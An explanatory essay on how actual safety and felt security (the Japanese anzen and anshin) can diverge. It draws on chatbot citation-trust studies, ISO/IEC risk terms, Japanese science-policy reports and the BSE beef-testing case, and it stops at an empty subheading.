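# Making AI safe and making it feel safe: why the two can come apart

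## Being safe and feeling safe

How safe a system is and how safe it feels can change independently. Its safety depends on how much harm it does and how often, while the feeling of safety depends on what the people who use it or live near it know about it and whom they trust. Japanese has an ordinary word for each, *anzen* (安全, safety) and *anshin* (安心, peace of mind), and Japanese policy and engineering bodies have debated how the two relate since the early 2000s. In official usage, *anzen* is a judgement that risk is low enough to accept, while *anshin* is subjective and depends on trust. The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence, where much of what developers and regulators do to justify confidence can raise it without changing the system.

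For example, source links can make people trust a chatbot's answer more without making it more accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people were invited to type any ten questions into a web page. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw only the answer. For others, software ran the finished answer through a Google search and attached one or five of the resulting links. The links were added after the answer was written, so they could not have made it more accurate, but participants still trusted it more. On a scale from 1 to 10, mean trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. Some participants got links chosen at random from other people's questions, and even those seem to have raised trust a little. In the researchers' regression, having a link increased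 trust by about 0.39 points, and choosing the link at random reduced that gain by about 0.27 points.

A link can reduce risk if the reader follows it and catches a mistake. But these readers moved the mouse over a link, which showed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. When they did inspect a random link, the extra trust disappeared. Nobody scored the answers for accuracy, and trust was measured with a single slider, so the results don't show how many people ended up believing something false. They do show that adding links raised readers' confidence without making the answers any better.

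Ding and colleagues collected their data in March 2024. Chatbots have improved enormously since then, but users' reading habits have changed less. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot in its user study, while their satisfaction stayed high. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people work with the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the assistant's answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them. When participants did check facts, the check was often weak because they went to the same sources the assistant had used.

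### Hazard, risk, safety and trust

The standard vocabulary of safety comes from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm after that event.

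If a chatbot sometimes gets drug doses wrong, that tendency is the hazard. People are exposed to it when they ask about their medicines, and the harmful event is a wrong dose in the reply. A patient who checks the dose against the leaflet in the box may still avoid harm. Source links help only at this last step, by giving the reader a chance to catch the error. If they also make the reader less inclined to check, some or all of that benefit disappears. A reader's confidence can therefore affect the risk even when the software has not changed.

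Exposure here means how often, and in what situations, people use or meet a system. It varies with popularity, so the risk of a single use has to be kept apart from the total harm a system does:

expected total harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × average severity

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. The guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from all hazards. The definition also depends on a value judgement, since engineers can estimate how often a machine will injure its operator but cannot determine by measurement what rate of injury is tolerable.

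Felt security, the English term used here for *anshin*, is a person's sense that nothing unacceptable will happen. No English phrase matches the Japanese exactly. In its 2020 report on felt security towards engineered systems, *工学システムに対する安心感と社会*, the Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議) considers "peace of mind", "relief" and "sense of security" and finds that none quite fits.

Trust is narrower, since it has to be trust in someone or something. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, adopts a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It separates this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. Someone may rely on a hospital's scheduling software without trusting it, because there is no other way to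 get an appointment. People can also feel secure with hardly any trust. The Science Council points out that *anshin* may rise because people know little about a risk or take no interest in it, and concludes that more of it is not always better.

Trustworthiness is whether a system or organisation deserves trust, regardless of how much people trust it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on the purpose of auditing, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate is full of measurements of trust but has hardly any of trustworthiness. Trust is easy to measure with polls. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. O'Neill argues that trustworthiness is much harder to establish because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, or their promises would fail at once. A similar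 imbalance can arise with chatbots even without any concealment. People can rate their trust in an answer on a slider, but only someone who knows the subject can check whether the answer is right.

### Four combinations

In *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*, the American security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) wrote, "Security is both a feeling and a reality." He argued that the reality depends on probabilities and on how well countermeasures work, while the feeling is a psychological reaction to the risks and the countermeasures. People can therefore be secure without feeling secure, or feel secure when they are not. Schneier thought English would be better off with a separate word for each.

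Crossing the two gives four combinations.

| | Reassured | Uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A frequent flyer sleeps through turbulence on a well-maintained airliner | The passenger in the next seat grips the armrest |
| **Unsafe** | A family sleeps soundly under a smoke alarm with a dead battery | A passenger asks to get out of a car because the driver is drunk |

The frequent flyer and the drunk driver's passenger have feelings that fit their circumstances, and the passenger's unease is useful because it gets them out of the car. The family has *false reassurance*, which means they feel more secure than their actual safety justifies. The nervous flyer has the opposite problem, *unwarranted unease*. Both are matters of degree. A feeling can also fit the facts even if the person didn't reason from them. The Science Council suggests, for example, that people who have flown many times come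 to trust the technology and the airline, and feel secure without ever judging the risk.

O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is Bernard Madoff, the fraudulent fund manager to whom supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions. For misplaced fear, Schneier compares American roads, which kill about 40,000 people a year, with aircraft, which kill hundreds worldwide, and asks why people who know these figures still fear aircraft more. People drive far more than they fly, but airlines are also much safer than cars per mile travelled. The Science Council makes a similar comparison for Japan. It observes that most of the public ignores the more than 3,000 deaths on the country's roads each year, but people worry about a radiation dose of one millisievert a year, which the council treats as medically harmless, until someone proves it absolutely safe.

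The grid is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which row a system belongs in. The Science Council's report cites a similar scheme, with safety as estimated by scientists and engineers on one axis and how reassured ordinary people feel on the other. Most things are said to fall where experts see safety and the public feels uneasy, but the report adds that experts in medicine and nuclear power often disagree among themselves. Calling a person's unease unwarranted means relying on an estimate that may be wrong. Commercial aircraft have decades of accident records, while a new AI system may have only a few months of testing, so there is less reason to be sure which feelings about the AI system are mistaken.

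### When reassurance adds to harm, and when it prevents it

False reassurance harms the person who believes it. Less obviously, reassurance can increase the total harm a system does even when the system has become safer.

Suppose people use an AI system a million times a year and one use in 10,000 causes harm, always of the same severity. The developer cuts that rate by 20% and accurately advertises the improvement, and use rises by 50%.

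| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Fix, no publicity | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Fix and publicity | 1,500,000 | 0.8 | 120 |

Each use is safer than before, but 20 more people come to harm, because the fix prevents 20 harms among existing uses and the new uses add 40. If a fix cuts the rate of harm by a fraction *c* and use grows by a fraction *g*, total harm rises whenever (1 − *c*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1. For a 20% cut, the break-even point is 25% growth. To offset 50% growth, the developer would have had to cut the rate by a third. With publicity but no fix, *c* is zero and any growth adds harm, so 50% growth would bring the total to 150.

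The arithmetic assumes that new uses carry the same risk as old ones, but they may well be riskier. Reassured users may bring the system harder questions or more dangerous jobs, or stop checking its output, so the rate of harm would rise along with the number of uses. The table also leaves out benefits. If the extra half a million uses do enough good, they may justify 20 additional harms, though the people harmed are not necessarily the ones who benefit.

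The largest assumption is that the new users would otherwise have done nothing risky. Suppose instead that they had been using an alternative that harms 2 people in every 10,000 uses. Their 500,000 uses would have caused 100 harms, bringing the total before the fix to 200. After they switch, the total is 120. Of the 80 harms prevented, the fix accounts for 20 and the publicity for 60, because the new users' 500,000 uses now cause 40 harms instead of 100. The publicity reduces total harm if the alternative causes more than 0.8 harms per 10,000 uses, which is the improved system's rate, and increases it if the alternative causes fewer.

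People sometimes avoid the safer option, as some have with vaccination. O'Neill describes parents, particularly in Germany and Britain, who refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the disease, and so put their own and other people's children at risk of measles. Reassuring those parents would have reduced harm without any change to the vaccine. Much the same is true of a traveller who drives a long distance out of fear of flying. Reassurance reduces harm in these cases only if the system is safer than what people do instead, though it need not be very safe in itself. A survey of people's confidence cannot establish this, because it depends on their alternatives.

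### Explanations, certificates and audits

AI systems often come with explanations, certificates or audits meant to show that they deserve confidence. An *explanation* is information about why a system gave a particular output or why that output is right, such as a written rationale or a picture highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A *certificate* is a formal statement, usually from a body other than the developer, that a system or the organisation behind it met a stated standard when assessed. An *audit* is a formal review, by insiders or outsiders, of whether a system or organisation complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures.

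People can see all of these, so each can directly affect how safe they feel. They reduce risk only if someone acts differently as a result, for example if a user notices from an explanation that an answer is wrong, or a developer repairs a fault to pass an assessment. The same kind of tool may have this effect in one case and not in another. In experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people more confident about visual puzzles but no more accurate. On verbal logic questions, people who saw AI-written explanations got more answers right and caught more of the AI's mistakes. O'Neill similarly argues that audits are worth having only if they support trustworthiness or help people see where it is missing.

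## How Japan's government and engineers define safety and peace of mind

Japan's government adopted *anzen* (safety) and *anshin* (peace of mind) as a joint aim in its second Science and Technology Basic Plan, which ran from 2001 to 2005. One of the plan's three visions of the country's future was of people living well, in safety and with peace of mind. The pairing soon spread beyond government. Karima (刈間理介, 2008) searched three national newspapers and the titles of Japanese books for terms such as "safety and peace of mind" and found a marked rise in their use between 2002 and 2004. In 2005 the Science Council complained that policymakers paired the two words in documents without paying enough attention to how they were related.

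### The education ministry's panel

The education and science ministry had already tried to define both words. In April 2003 it convened a panel of 13 people, including engineers from Hitachi, NEC and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and academics from medicine, law and disaster research. In its interim report that September, the panel defined safety as an objective judgement that people and their communities are not harmed, and that nothing owned by people, organisations or the public, whether tangible or intangible, is damaged.

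The panel first defined safety as an objective judgement that there is no harm. A page later, it reasoned that nobody can foresee everything that might happen, so safety has to mean reducing risk to a level that society can accept. Because that level changes with circumstances, the panel said, those responsible for safety have to keep talking with the public. It kept both definitions, though the second rests on a social judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

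The panel wrote that peace of mind depends heavily on each person's subjective judgement. It recorded two descriptions of it. In the first, people have peace of mind if they believe things will not turn out very differently from what their knowledge and experience lead them to expect. In the second, they believe that nothing unexpected will happen and that they could accept it if something did. Both descriptions concern expectations as much as harm. For example, a family living beside a river that floods every few years may have moved its valuables upstairs and feel calm about the next flood, even though the house is not safe from it.

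The panel then gave the word two further meanings, both ideals. In the first, the parties concerned secure a level of safety that society has agreed on and build trust with one another. The panel argued that without this trust, an organisation can repeatedly tell people they are safe and still not reassure them. In the second, which the panel considered real peace of mind, people understand safety well and stay prepared. It warned that complete peace of mind makes people careless and so puts them in more danger when something goes wrong. The panel cited no evidence about carelessness, but the Copilot users who saw no need to check answers with citations behaved much as it feared.

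Anyone who wants to measure *anshin* needs to distinguish its everyday meaning from the ideal ones. The family asleep under a smoke alarm with a dead battery has peace of mind in the everyday sense but not in the ideal sense, because nobody has secured the agreed level of safety. A survey that asks people whether they feel at ease can measure only the everyday sense.

The panel's final report of April 2004 repeated the basic definitions. The ministry's slides on the report list five features of the society Japan should aim for. One is that people actually feel peace of mind as well as having their safety secured. The corresponding feature in the summary of the interim report was a society that can turn safety into peace of mind through trust. Both versions made peace of mind an aim of science policy. The panel had already proposed ranking problems partly by how much they add to public anxiety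 and how far countermeasures would dispel it, so a measure could gain priority for reassuring people as well as for reducing a risk. Its list of threats to safety and peace of mind was correspondingly broad, including terrorism, earthquakes, bullying at school, falling share prices and pension cuts.

Tatsuhiro Kamisato, who wrote a book on food risk, objected to this use of *anshin* (peace of mind) in a talk at the agriculture ministry's policy research institute. The word began as a Buddhist term, and peace of mind is hard to measure objectively. Kamisato argued that once a government makes it a target, nobody can say how much is enough, and pursuing it can reduce freedom, diversity and people's willingness to try new things. The panel had already noted a similar danger with safety, which can reduce convenience, freedom and privacy. But it set a limit on the pursuit of safety, at least in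 principle, at the level of risk that society accepts, and it named no such limit for peace of mind.

The Council for Science and Technology Policy, the government's senior body for science policy, set targets only for safety. Its project team (2005) defined risk as the probability of a threatening event together with the degree of damage, and called for better sensors, disaster monitoring, vaccines and defences against cyberattacks. The team considered public anxiety only when choosing its fields, favouring fast-growing threats that people cannot avoid and were likely to worry about more in future. It also recommended that the government withhold information whose release could create new threats or increase the expected damage. Withholding such information may well make people safer, but it also requires them to trust officials about things they cannot see.

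### Low burglary, high fear

In June 2005 the Science Council published a report subtitled "Connecting safety and peace of mind". It defined safety as the absence of any likely danger or harm, judged objectively, and peace of mind as the absence of anxiety. It called them matters of different dimensions, using death as an example. A state can protect people from accidents, disasters and disease, but it cannot change the fact that they will die, and many turn to religion for comfort about that. A person can therefore have one without the other. The council argued that people today nevertheless look to the state and technology for both, because they depend on them so heavily for safety.

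The council also saw friction because safety comes in degrees, while people tend either to feel at ease or not. If people feel at ease only when there is no risk at all, a measure that leaves some risk won't reassure them. The council thought this had happened with the testing of beef cattle for BSE. It found the demand for zero risk understandable, because tolerating even a small risk means accepting that somebody may be harmed, and each person's life and health are irreplaceable to that person. Its answer was that every useful thing carries some risk, that reducing risk costs money, and that the public should help decide how far to reduce it.

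To show how much safety and peace of mind can differ, the council cited the International Crime Victims Survey of 2000, which covered 33 countries. In Japan, 1.2% of respondents had suffered a burglary or attempted burglary, among the lowest rates in the survey, yet 34% thought they were likely to be burgled, among the highest.

The comparison depends on the period each percentage covers. The council's report gives the period for the fear as "within one month" and gives none for the burglaries. The month is probably a mistake, because the survey's standard question covers the next twelve months. The survey's headline victim rates also cover a year. If both figures are annual and burglary continued at the same rate, at least 96% of the worried people would not be burgled that year, even if every victim were among them. If the question did cover a single month, the ratio of worried people to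 victims would be about twelve times as high, since an annual rate of 1.2% is roughly 0.1% a month.

The 34% is the share of people who considered a burglary likely, not an estimate of each household's risk. Fear may also partly explain the low burglary rate, because worried people lock their doors. Even so, it would be hard to infer Japan's burglary rate from its residents' worries.

The council suggested, only as a hypothesis, that Japan has an unusually wide gap between safety and peace of mind. It looked to trust for an explanation. In the same survey, nearly 90% of Americans considered their police useful and good at preventing crime, compared with fewer than 60% of Japanese. Japan also had the largest share of people who wanted harsher punishment as a remedy for youth crime, at 48.1%, compared with 14.3% in the United States. The council thought harsher sentences might make people feel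 more secure, but left open whether they prevent crime.

### Value judgements in "objective" safety

Two months later, the Science Council's safety engineering committee examined the other half of the contrast, the idea that safety is objective. It first observed that people can point to dangers one at a time, while safety is the absence of all of them. The committee preferred the approach of the ISO/IEC guide, which defines safety through tolerable risk. It rejected some people's view that safety means no accident can ever happen, because only doing nothing would guarantee that.

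Under this approach, a machine's makers have to identify every hazard in advance, assess the risks and reduce those that are too high. A long record without accidents is not enough to make the machine safe. Some risk always remains, and the committee divided it into a level that practically everyone accepts and a higher level that people tolerate because they want the benefits and further protection would cost too much. Engineers call a system safe once they have removed all risk above the higher level.

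This procedure involves value judgements at several points. The guide refers to a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. Insurers can express harm in money and multiply it by its probability, but the committee noted that machine engineers leave the method open. Engineers also have to compare the severity of different kinds of harm, and the committee considered severity partly subjective. Finally, somebody has to set the limit on acceptable risk. Workers just after the war faced risks that would be unacceptable now. The committee also expected people to set different limits for an adventurer who chooses a dangerous trip, a driver in their own car and a train passenger who has handed control to a professional.

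The choice is visible in the risk matrix, a common tool for such decisions. Engineers put the severity of a harm on one axis and its frequency on the other, and each cell contains a rating of the risk. In an example that the Science Council discussed in its 2020 report, the ratings include 2 for tolerable, 3 for unacceptable and 4 for wholly unacceptable. Catastrophic harm was rated 2 or 3 when it was improbable or rare, but some committee members thought every cell in the catastrophic column should contain a 4.

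The committee concluded that an organisation may fill in the cells according to its own values, as long as the rating never gets milder as severity or frequency rises. If it puts a 4 in the lowest-frequency cell of the catastrophic column, every other cell in that column must also be a 4. The organisation has then decided never to design, build or use anything that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

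Multiplying an accident's frequency by its death toll could not express such a decision. An accident that kills 1,000 people once in a million years and an accident that kills one person every thousand years both cause an average of 0.001 deaths a year, so this method rates them as equal. An engineer using a matrix may accept the second and refuse the first. Two engineers can therefore agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether a system is safe.

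The Science Council's engineers proposed two limits for society as a whole, called criteria A and B. They published the scheme in 2017 and added the column on feelings in 2020.

| Level of risk | What follows for the system | Who feels secure |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than criterion A | Unacceptable, except in special circumstances | The great majority do not |
| Between A and B | Weigh the risk against benefits, costs, feasibility and alternatives, and keep reducing it | Some do not |
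| Better than criterion B | No further improvement needed; spend the money on other risks | Occasionally someone does not |

Engineers call the middle region ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk there may be acceptable in one society and not in another, or acceptable only until a better alternative appears. The committee wanted the people concerned to agree on the limits and to publish both the procedure and the result. This makes safety objective in a sense, because outsiders can inspect how the decision was made, but the decision still reflects the values of those who took part. The committee admitted that Japan had no established method for reaching such an agreement, which leaves a definition of safety based on social consensus incomplete.

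The column on feelings gives the committee's expectations, not survey results. The burglary figures show that a country can have a great deal of fear about a low risk, although it seems reasonable to expect fewer people to feel uneasy as risk falls.

### A third notion, *anshin-kan*

The council's engineers had earlier called safety objective and peace of mind (*anshin*) subjective. By 2020 they had stopped doing so, and reported a view that both are partly objective and partly subjective, differing only in the proportions. They also distinguished *anshin* from *anshin-kan* (安心感), literally the feeling of *anshin*.

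The committee provisionally defined *anshin* as a system being safe and people being able to believe it is safe, either because they understand how it works or because they can trust the explanation or the person who gives it. So defined, peace of mind corresponds almost one to one with safety, which gives it a degree of objectivity. *Anshin-kan*, by contrast, belongs entirely to the individual. It depends on a person's own standard for acceptable risk, which may be stricter or laxer than society's, and the committee did not think that experts or anyone else could give it to them.

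The committee can use the distinction to describe mistakes. People may have peace of mind about a system that fails criterion A because their personal standard is lax, they lack information or they have misunderstood what they were told. Others may lack peace of mind about a system that meets criterion B because they cannot accept any risk. Business travellers can fall in between. They fly because they have no other practical way to get abroad, and they judge flying to be safe, but some remain uneasy.

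People don't strictly observe the distinction in everyday Japanese, and the committee wrote that it needed more work. In this report, felt security matches the everyday meaning of *anshin*. In the committee's narrower vocabulary, it is closer to *anshin-kan*, because people can feel secure even when the system is dangerous.

### Safety multiplied by trust

The committee summed up its starting point in a formula:

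peace of mind = safety × trust

The model comes from a 2016 textbook by Masao Mukaidono, the engineer who had chaired the safety engineering committee in 2005. It defines peace of mind as safety multiplied by trust. The company or government that runs a system provides the safety, and the people who use it or live with it have the peace of mind. The formula has no units, and the committee did not measure any of its terms. Multiplying safety by trust, rather than adding them, means that even a perfectly safe system gives people no peace of mind if they have no trust.

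Suppose safety and trust each run from 0 to 1, and compare two systems.

| | Safety | Trust | Peace of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe system that people distrust | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Dangerous system that people trust | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Someone who knows only that peace of mind is 0.27 cannot tell whether the system is the safe one or the dangerous one. The operator of the safe system should try to earn trust, while the operator of the dangerous one should repair the system and warn people to trust it less until that is done. The warning would lower peace of mind further, so an operator trying to maximize peace of mind has a reason not to give it. An operator that starts with 0.3 for both safety and trust can reach 0.27 by raising either to 0.9, and would presumably choose whichever is cheaper.

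So even if the formula is right, measured peace of mind is not evidence that a system is safe. A separate estimate of trust would help only if the formula were reliable enough to calculate safety from the two. In practice, someone has to examine the system to find out whether it is safe.

#### Why the formula leaves out false reassurance

The formula has a more serious problem at the other end of the scale. The committee explained that peace of mind in the model is less than 1, and drew two lessons. The formula can express the first, that people will not be at ease with a safe system unless they trust it, but not the second, that they should not trust an unsafe system so much that they feel too secure.

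If trust cannot exceed 1, then safety multiplied by trust cannot exceed safety. For a system with a safety of 0.2, complete trust gives a peace of mind of 0.2, which is exactly the amount its safety justifies, and any less trust gives unwarranted unease. The formula therefore cannot represent false reassurance, although the committee describes several ways in which it comes about.

To see why, suppose safety and trust can only be 0 or 1. Multiplying them gives a peace of mind of 1 if the system is safe and people trust it, and 0 otherwise, which is the committee's provisional definition of *anshin* in numbers. A dangerous system that people trust scores 0, as if its users were worried, even though they are calm. The definition excludes false reassurance because it counts people's trust as *anshin* only when the system is safe.

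Letting trust exceed 1 would make the formula true whatever anyone felt, because "trust" would then just mean felt security divided by safety. Someone whose felt security is 0.8 when the system's safety is 0.2, for example, would have a trust of 4. The product of safety and trust makes more sense as a description of the peace of mind that society should want, which is high only if the system is safe and people know it. A study of how people feel would have to record their felt security and the system's safety separately and see which is higher.

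#### Four kinds of trust

The committee divided trust into four kinds:

- trust in institutions and organisations
- trust in science, technology and experts
- trust in one's own knowledge
- trust in collective knowledge, meaning what other people know

A person can have more of one of these four kinds of trust than another. Someone who has read a great deal about a chemical may trust their own knowledge and therefore doubt the official expert. The formula uses a single number for trust, and the committee did not say how to combine the four kinds into one. Its wording suggests that people need all four, but that could be calculated in several ways. Suppose someone scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on trust in institutions. The average is 0.7, the lowest score is 0.1 and the product of all four is about 0.07. For a system with a safety of 0.9, these give a peace of mind of 0.63, 0.09 and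 about 0.07 respectively.

The committee split trust in institutions into trust in the operator (including its local managers and staff), in the local government, in the part of the national government that promotes the technology, and in the part that regulates its safety. A public authority often has to mediate between the other parties, but if it also promotes the project, it has a stake in the outcome. The committee thought trust would then be hard to build. Residents may distrust such an authority because they understand its position correctly.

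### Science against sentiment

People often explain the gap between safety and peace of mind by saying that experts reason about risk while the public reacts with feeling. The Science Council expressed this as two formulas in its 2005 report, in a chapter on absolute safety and risk management that uses food as its example. Risk for the expert is the severity of a hazard multiplied by the probability of encountering it, while risk for everyone else is severity plus emotion. Because the second formula omits probability, making a harm a thousand times less likely would reduce the expert's risk a thousandfold but leave the layperson's unchanged.

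The chapter recommended both spreading correct scientific knowledge to reduce anxiety and building trust in those who manage the risks. It acknowledged that this had not gone well so far, and called food additives and pesticide residues failures of risk communication. Both regularly ranked near the top of Japanese consumers' worries, despite strict controls and many years without harm to health.

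Fifteen years later the council's engineers rejected the view that correct knowledge is enough to clear up people's misunderstandings and give them peace of mind. They wrote that it is hard to give the public that knowledge, and that people who have it will not necessarily draw the conclusion experts expect, because their values differ. As the risk matrix illustrates, knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe does not settle whether someone should accept it.

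The engineers still wanted trust to come from people who are well informed and interested, and they suspected that for many systems the public had never received a proper account of what is known and what is not. The 2005 safety engineering committee had been more specific. It wanted people to know how a system is made safe and what the worst outcome would be, and to have agreed to the remaining risk. This information may well make some people more anxious, but it would bring their feelings closer to the facts.

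Some Japanese risk researchers reject the contrast between scientific safety and sentimental peace of mind. They argue that scientists often understand a danger incompletely, so their judgements are uncertain too, and that laypeople reasonably consider economic and social conditions and their own relations with the people involved. In their view, cooperation in daily life among everyone concerned with a risk does more for peace of mind than lessons in science.

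The first part of this argument is persuasive, and the engineers' own account of safety supports it, since they found value judgements in the method as well as in the public's reaction to it. But this does not mean that safety and peace of mind can be merged again. How many homes are burgled is still a separate question from how many residents expect a burglary. Cooperation, like every other source of trust, can also lead people to trust something unsafe. Neighbours who get on well with a factory's managers may trust them whether or not the factory is safe, unless the cooperation includes a chance to inspect it.

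#### Peace of mind first

The 2020 committee included specialists in *kansei* engineering, a Japanese field that studies feelings scientifically and applies the results to design. Engineers normally make a system safe and then try to win people's trust in it. The specialists proposed starting instead with what people regard as safe and what puts them at ease, and then developing technology that meets those conditions.

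The specialists modelled the idea on advice for parents who have lost a child's trust. The parents should stop contradicting or advising the child, and do what the child asks wherever they can. The child gradually regains trust and becomes willing to listen again. The specialists compared this with the situation after an accident or scandal involving an engineering system, when even good advice from the system's operator may be useless or harmful.

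The proposal is right that an explanation from a distrusted operator may achieve nothing, but its analogy is less convincing. The children in the story regain their trust and then accept their parents' advice, which implies that the parents knew best all along. The view that the public only needs more knowledge rests on much the same assumption. An operator that has hidden a defect is in a different position from the parents, and people who question it are not being childish. The conditions people name also may not be the ones that prevent harm. If passengers feel safer in a heavier-looking vehicle, a manufacturer could satisfy them by changing only the styling.

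The committee's account of a blackout better supports starting from people's worries. After an earthquake in Hokkaido cut off power across the island, the largest local chain of convenience stores kept more than 1,000 shops open, 95% of its total. It had prepared kits for running the tills from car batteries, and it cooked hot food on gas. Japanese households lose power only 0.14 times a year on average, so few people could have had much practice coping without it. The committee observed that people can feel surprisingly secure in an emergency once they see how they will get through it. In 2003 the panel had similarly described peace of mind as the belief that one could accept whatever happened. The belief was well founded here, because the open shops made the blackout less harmful as well as less frightening.

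Japanese allows "safety" and *anshin* (peace of mind) in either order, and the second Basic Plan put *anshin* first. In *Thresholds of Safety and Anshin and Issues for Social Systems*, Tanaka (2021) asked why one academic society's subcommittee on the subject puts "safety" first in its name, and whether vested interests in safety stand in the way of social systems that would support *anshin*. Questioning the order is fair where people already have a high level of safety but little peace of mind. Elsewhere, starting with safety has a practical advantage, because an organisation that secures it first will not be reassuring people about something dangerous.

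### What railway users mean by *anshin*

Nearly all these definitions come from committees, and passengers or residents may use the words differently. *Correspondence between the Subject of Safety and the Subject of Anshin in Railways* (Inutsuka and Saruwatari, 2015) used a questionnaire to examine whether railway users associate the same things with safety and with *anshin* (peace of mind). Railway companies generally assume that the two go together, and work on safety partly to give passengers peace of mind.

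The researchers assumed that anxiety explains *anshin*, so they looked at what users were anxious about. They found two ideas of *anshin*, one based on anxiety about safety and the other on anxiety about whether the railway will meet users' expectations. A passenger might, for example, worry about missing a connection without fearing a crash. A missed connection would normally not count as harm under the ISO/IEC guide, but worrying about one does reduce peace of mind as the 2003 panel described it, which is confidence that things will go roughly as expected.

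The study assumes that peace of mind is the absence of anxiety. If it is more than that, for instance a positive trust in the driver or the company, questions about anxiety will miss part of it. Even so, the finding complicates any survey that simply asks passengers how much *anshin* a railway gives them, because some may answer about accidents and others about the timetable. Inutsuka and Saruwatari advise railway companies to recognise that there are two concepts and decide which one to adopt. A company concerned with accidents might spend money on brakes and signals, and one concerned with expectations might spend it on punctual trains and better announcements, yet either could then report that its passengers had more *anshin*.

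## Japanese cases: beef testing, the Toyosu market and nuclear power

In three well-known Japanese disputes, the public's peace of mind did not match actual safety. Slaughterhouses tested beef cattle that were too young for the test to work, Tokyo delayed opening a fish market that its experts considered safe, and the nuclear industry claimed its plants were safer than they were.

### Testing every beef cow

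BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease) is a fatal brain disease that cattle catch from feed containing the remains of infected cattle. Scientists believe that people who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal. Japan announced its first suspected case of BSE on 10 September 2001. By late October it had banned meat-and-bone meal from animal feed, ordered slaughterhouses to remove and burn the parts of a carcass where the infectious agent collects, and begun testing all cattle slaughtered for food.

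The government had first planned to test only cattle aged 30 months or more. The Science Council recounts that farm cooperatives, consumer groups and the ruling party's BSE task force asked it to test all cattle, arguing that selling tested and untested beef side by side would cause confusion.

The test uses a sample of brainstem taken after slaughter, so it can find the disease only once enough of an abnormal protein, called a prion, has built up there. Calves usually swallow the agent soon after birth, but it takes years to spread from the gut to the brain. The Food Safety Commission of Japan's *日本における牛海綿状脳症（BSE）対策について* (2004), an interim report on the country's BSE measures, describes a British experiment that tracked this spread. Researchers fed 30 four-month-old calves 100 grams each of brain from cattle with BSE, killed a few at intervals and checked their tissues. At 22 and 26 months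 after the feeding, they found no infectivity in any tissue they examined. They first found it in the brain at 32 months, when the animals were three years old and about three months away from showing symptoms. The timing is approximate because they killed so few animals at each stage.

A negative result from a young animal is therefore weak evidence that it is healthy, and about three quarters of the cattle slaughtered in Japan were no more than 30 months old. Removing the dangerous parts works whatever the animal's age. The commission cited an estimate that these parts contain more than 99% of the infectivity in a sick animal, although scientists had extrapolated this figure from scrapie, a related disease of sheep.

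By the end of July 2004, slaughterhouses had tested 3,451,152 cattle and found nine with BSE. The commission concluded that Japan could stop testing cattle too young for the test to detect infection without increasing the risk to people, as long as it kept removing the dangerous parts from all cattle. It could not say exactly at what age the test could first detect infection. Two of the nine infected animals were 21 and 23 months old, and their brainstems held an estimated 1/500 to 1/1,000 as much abnormal protein as the others'. In May 2005 the commission found that testing only from 21 months would leave the risk almost unchanged, and the government adopted that limit in August.

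Later results supported this decision. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counted 14,336,648 tests at slaughter by the end of June 2013, which found 21 infected animals, or about one in 680,000. Japan found 36 in all, including cattle that had died on farms. The ministry also gave their ages:

| Age in months | Infected cattle | Of which found by tests at slaughter |
|---|---|---|
| Under 21 | 0 | 0 |
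| 21–40 | 2 | 2 |
| 41–60 | 3 | 1 |
| 61–80 | 17 | 9 |
| Over 80 | 14 | 9 |

Testing older animals did make beef somewhat safer, because slaughterhouses do not remove the spinal cord perfectly and withdrawing an infected animal altogether makes up for such lapses. At five inspection sites, suction took out 81% of the cord on average, and as little as 53%, before workers split the carcass, so they had to remove the rest by hand. The Science Council's chapter on food was therefore too dismissive when it denied that testing was a safety measure at all. The government's original 30-month limit would also have missed both of the young infected animals.

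The risk was small even before the controls began, however. The Food Safety Commission estimated that beef eaten in Japan before then would cause between 0.1 and 0.9 cases of vCJD in a population of 120 million. It started from a pessimistic British forecast of 5,000 patients from about a million infected cattle, or one patient for every 200 cattle. It estimated that between 5 and 35 infected cattle had entered Japan's food supply, which gives 0.025 to 0.175 patients. It then multiplied by 5.4, because Japan has more people than Britain and a much larger share of them have the gene variant that nearly all known patients had.

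The feed ban probably did the most to end the disease. According to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, the last infected animal was born in January 2002, three months after the ban began.

#### What the tests did for confidence

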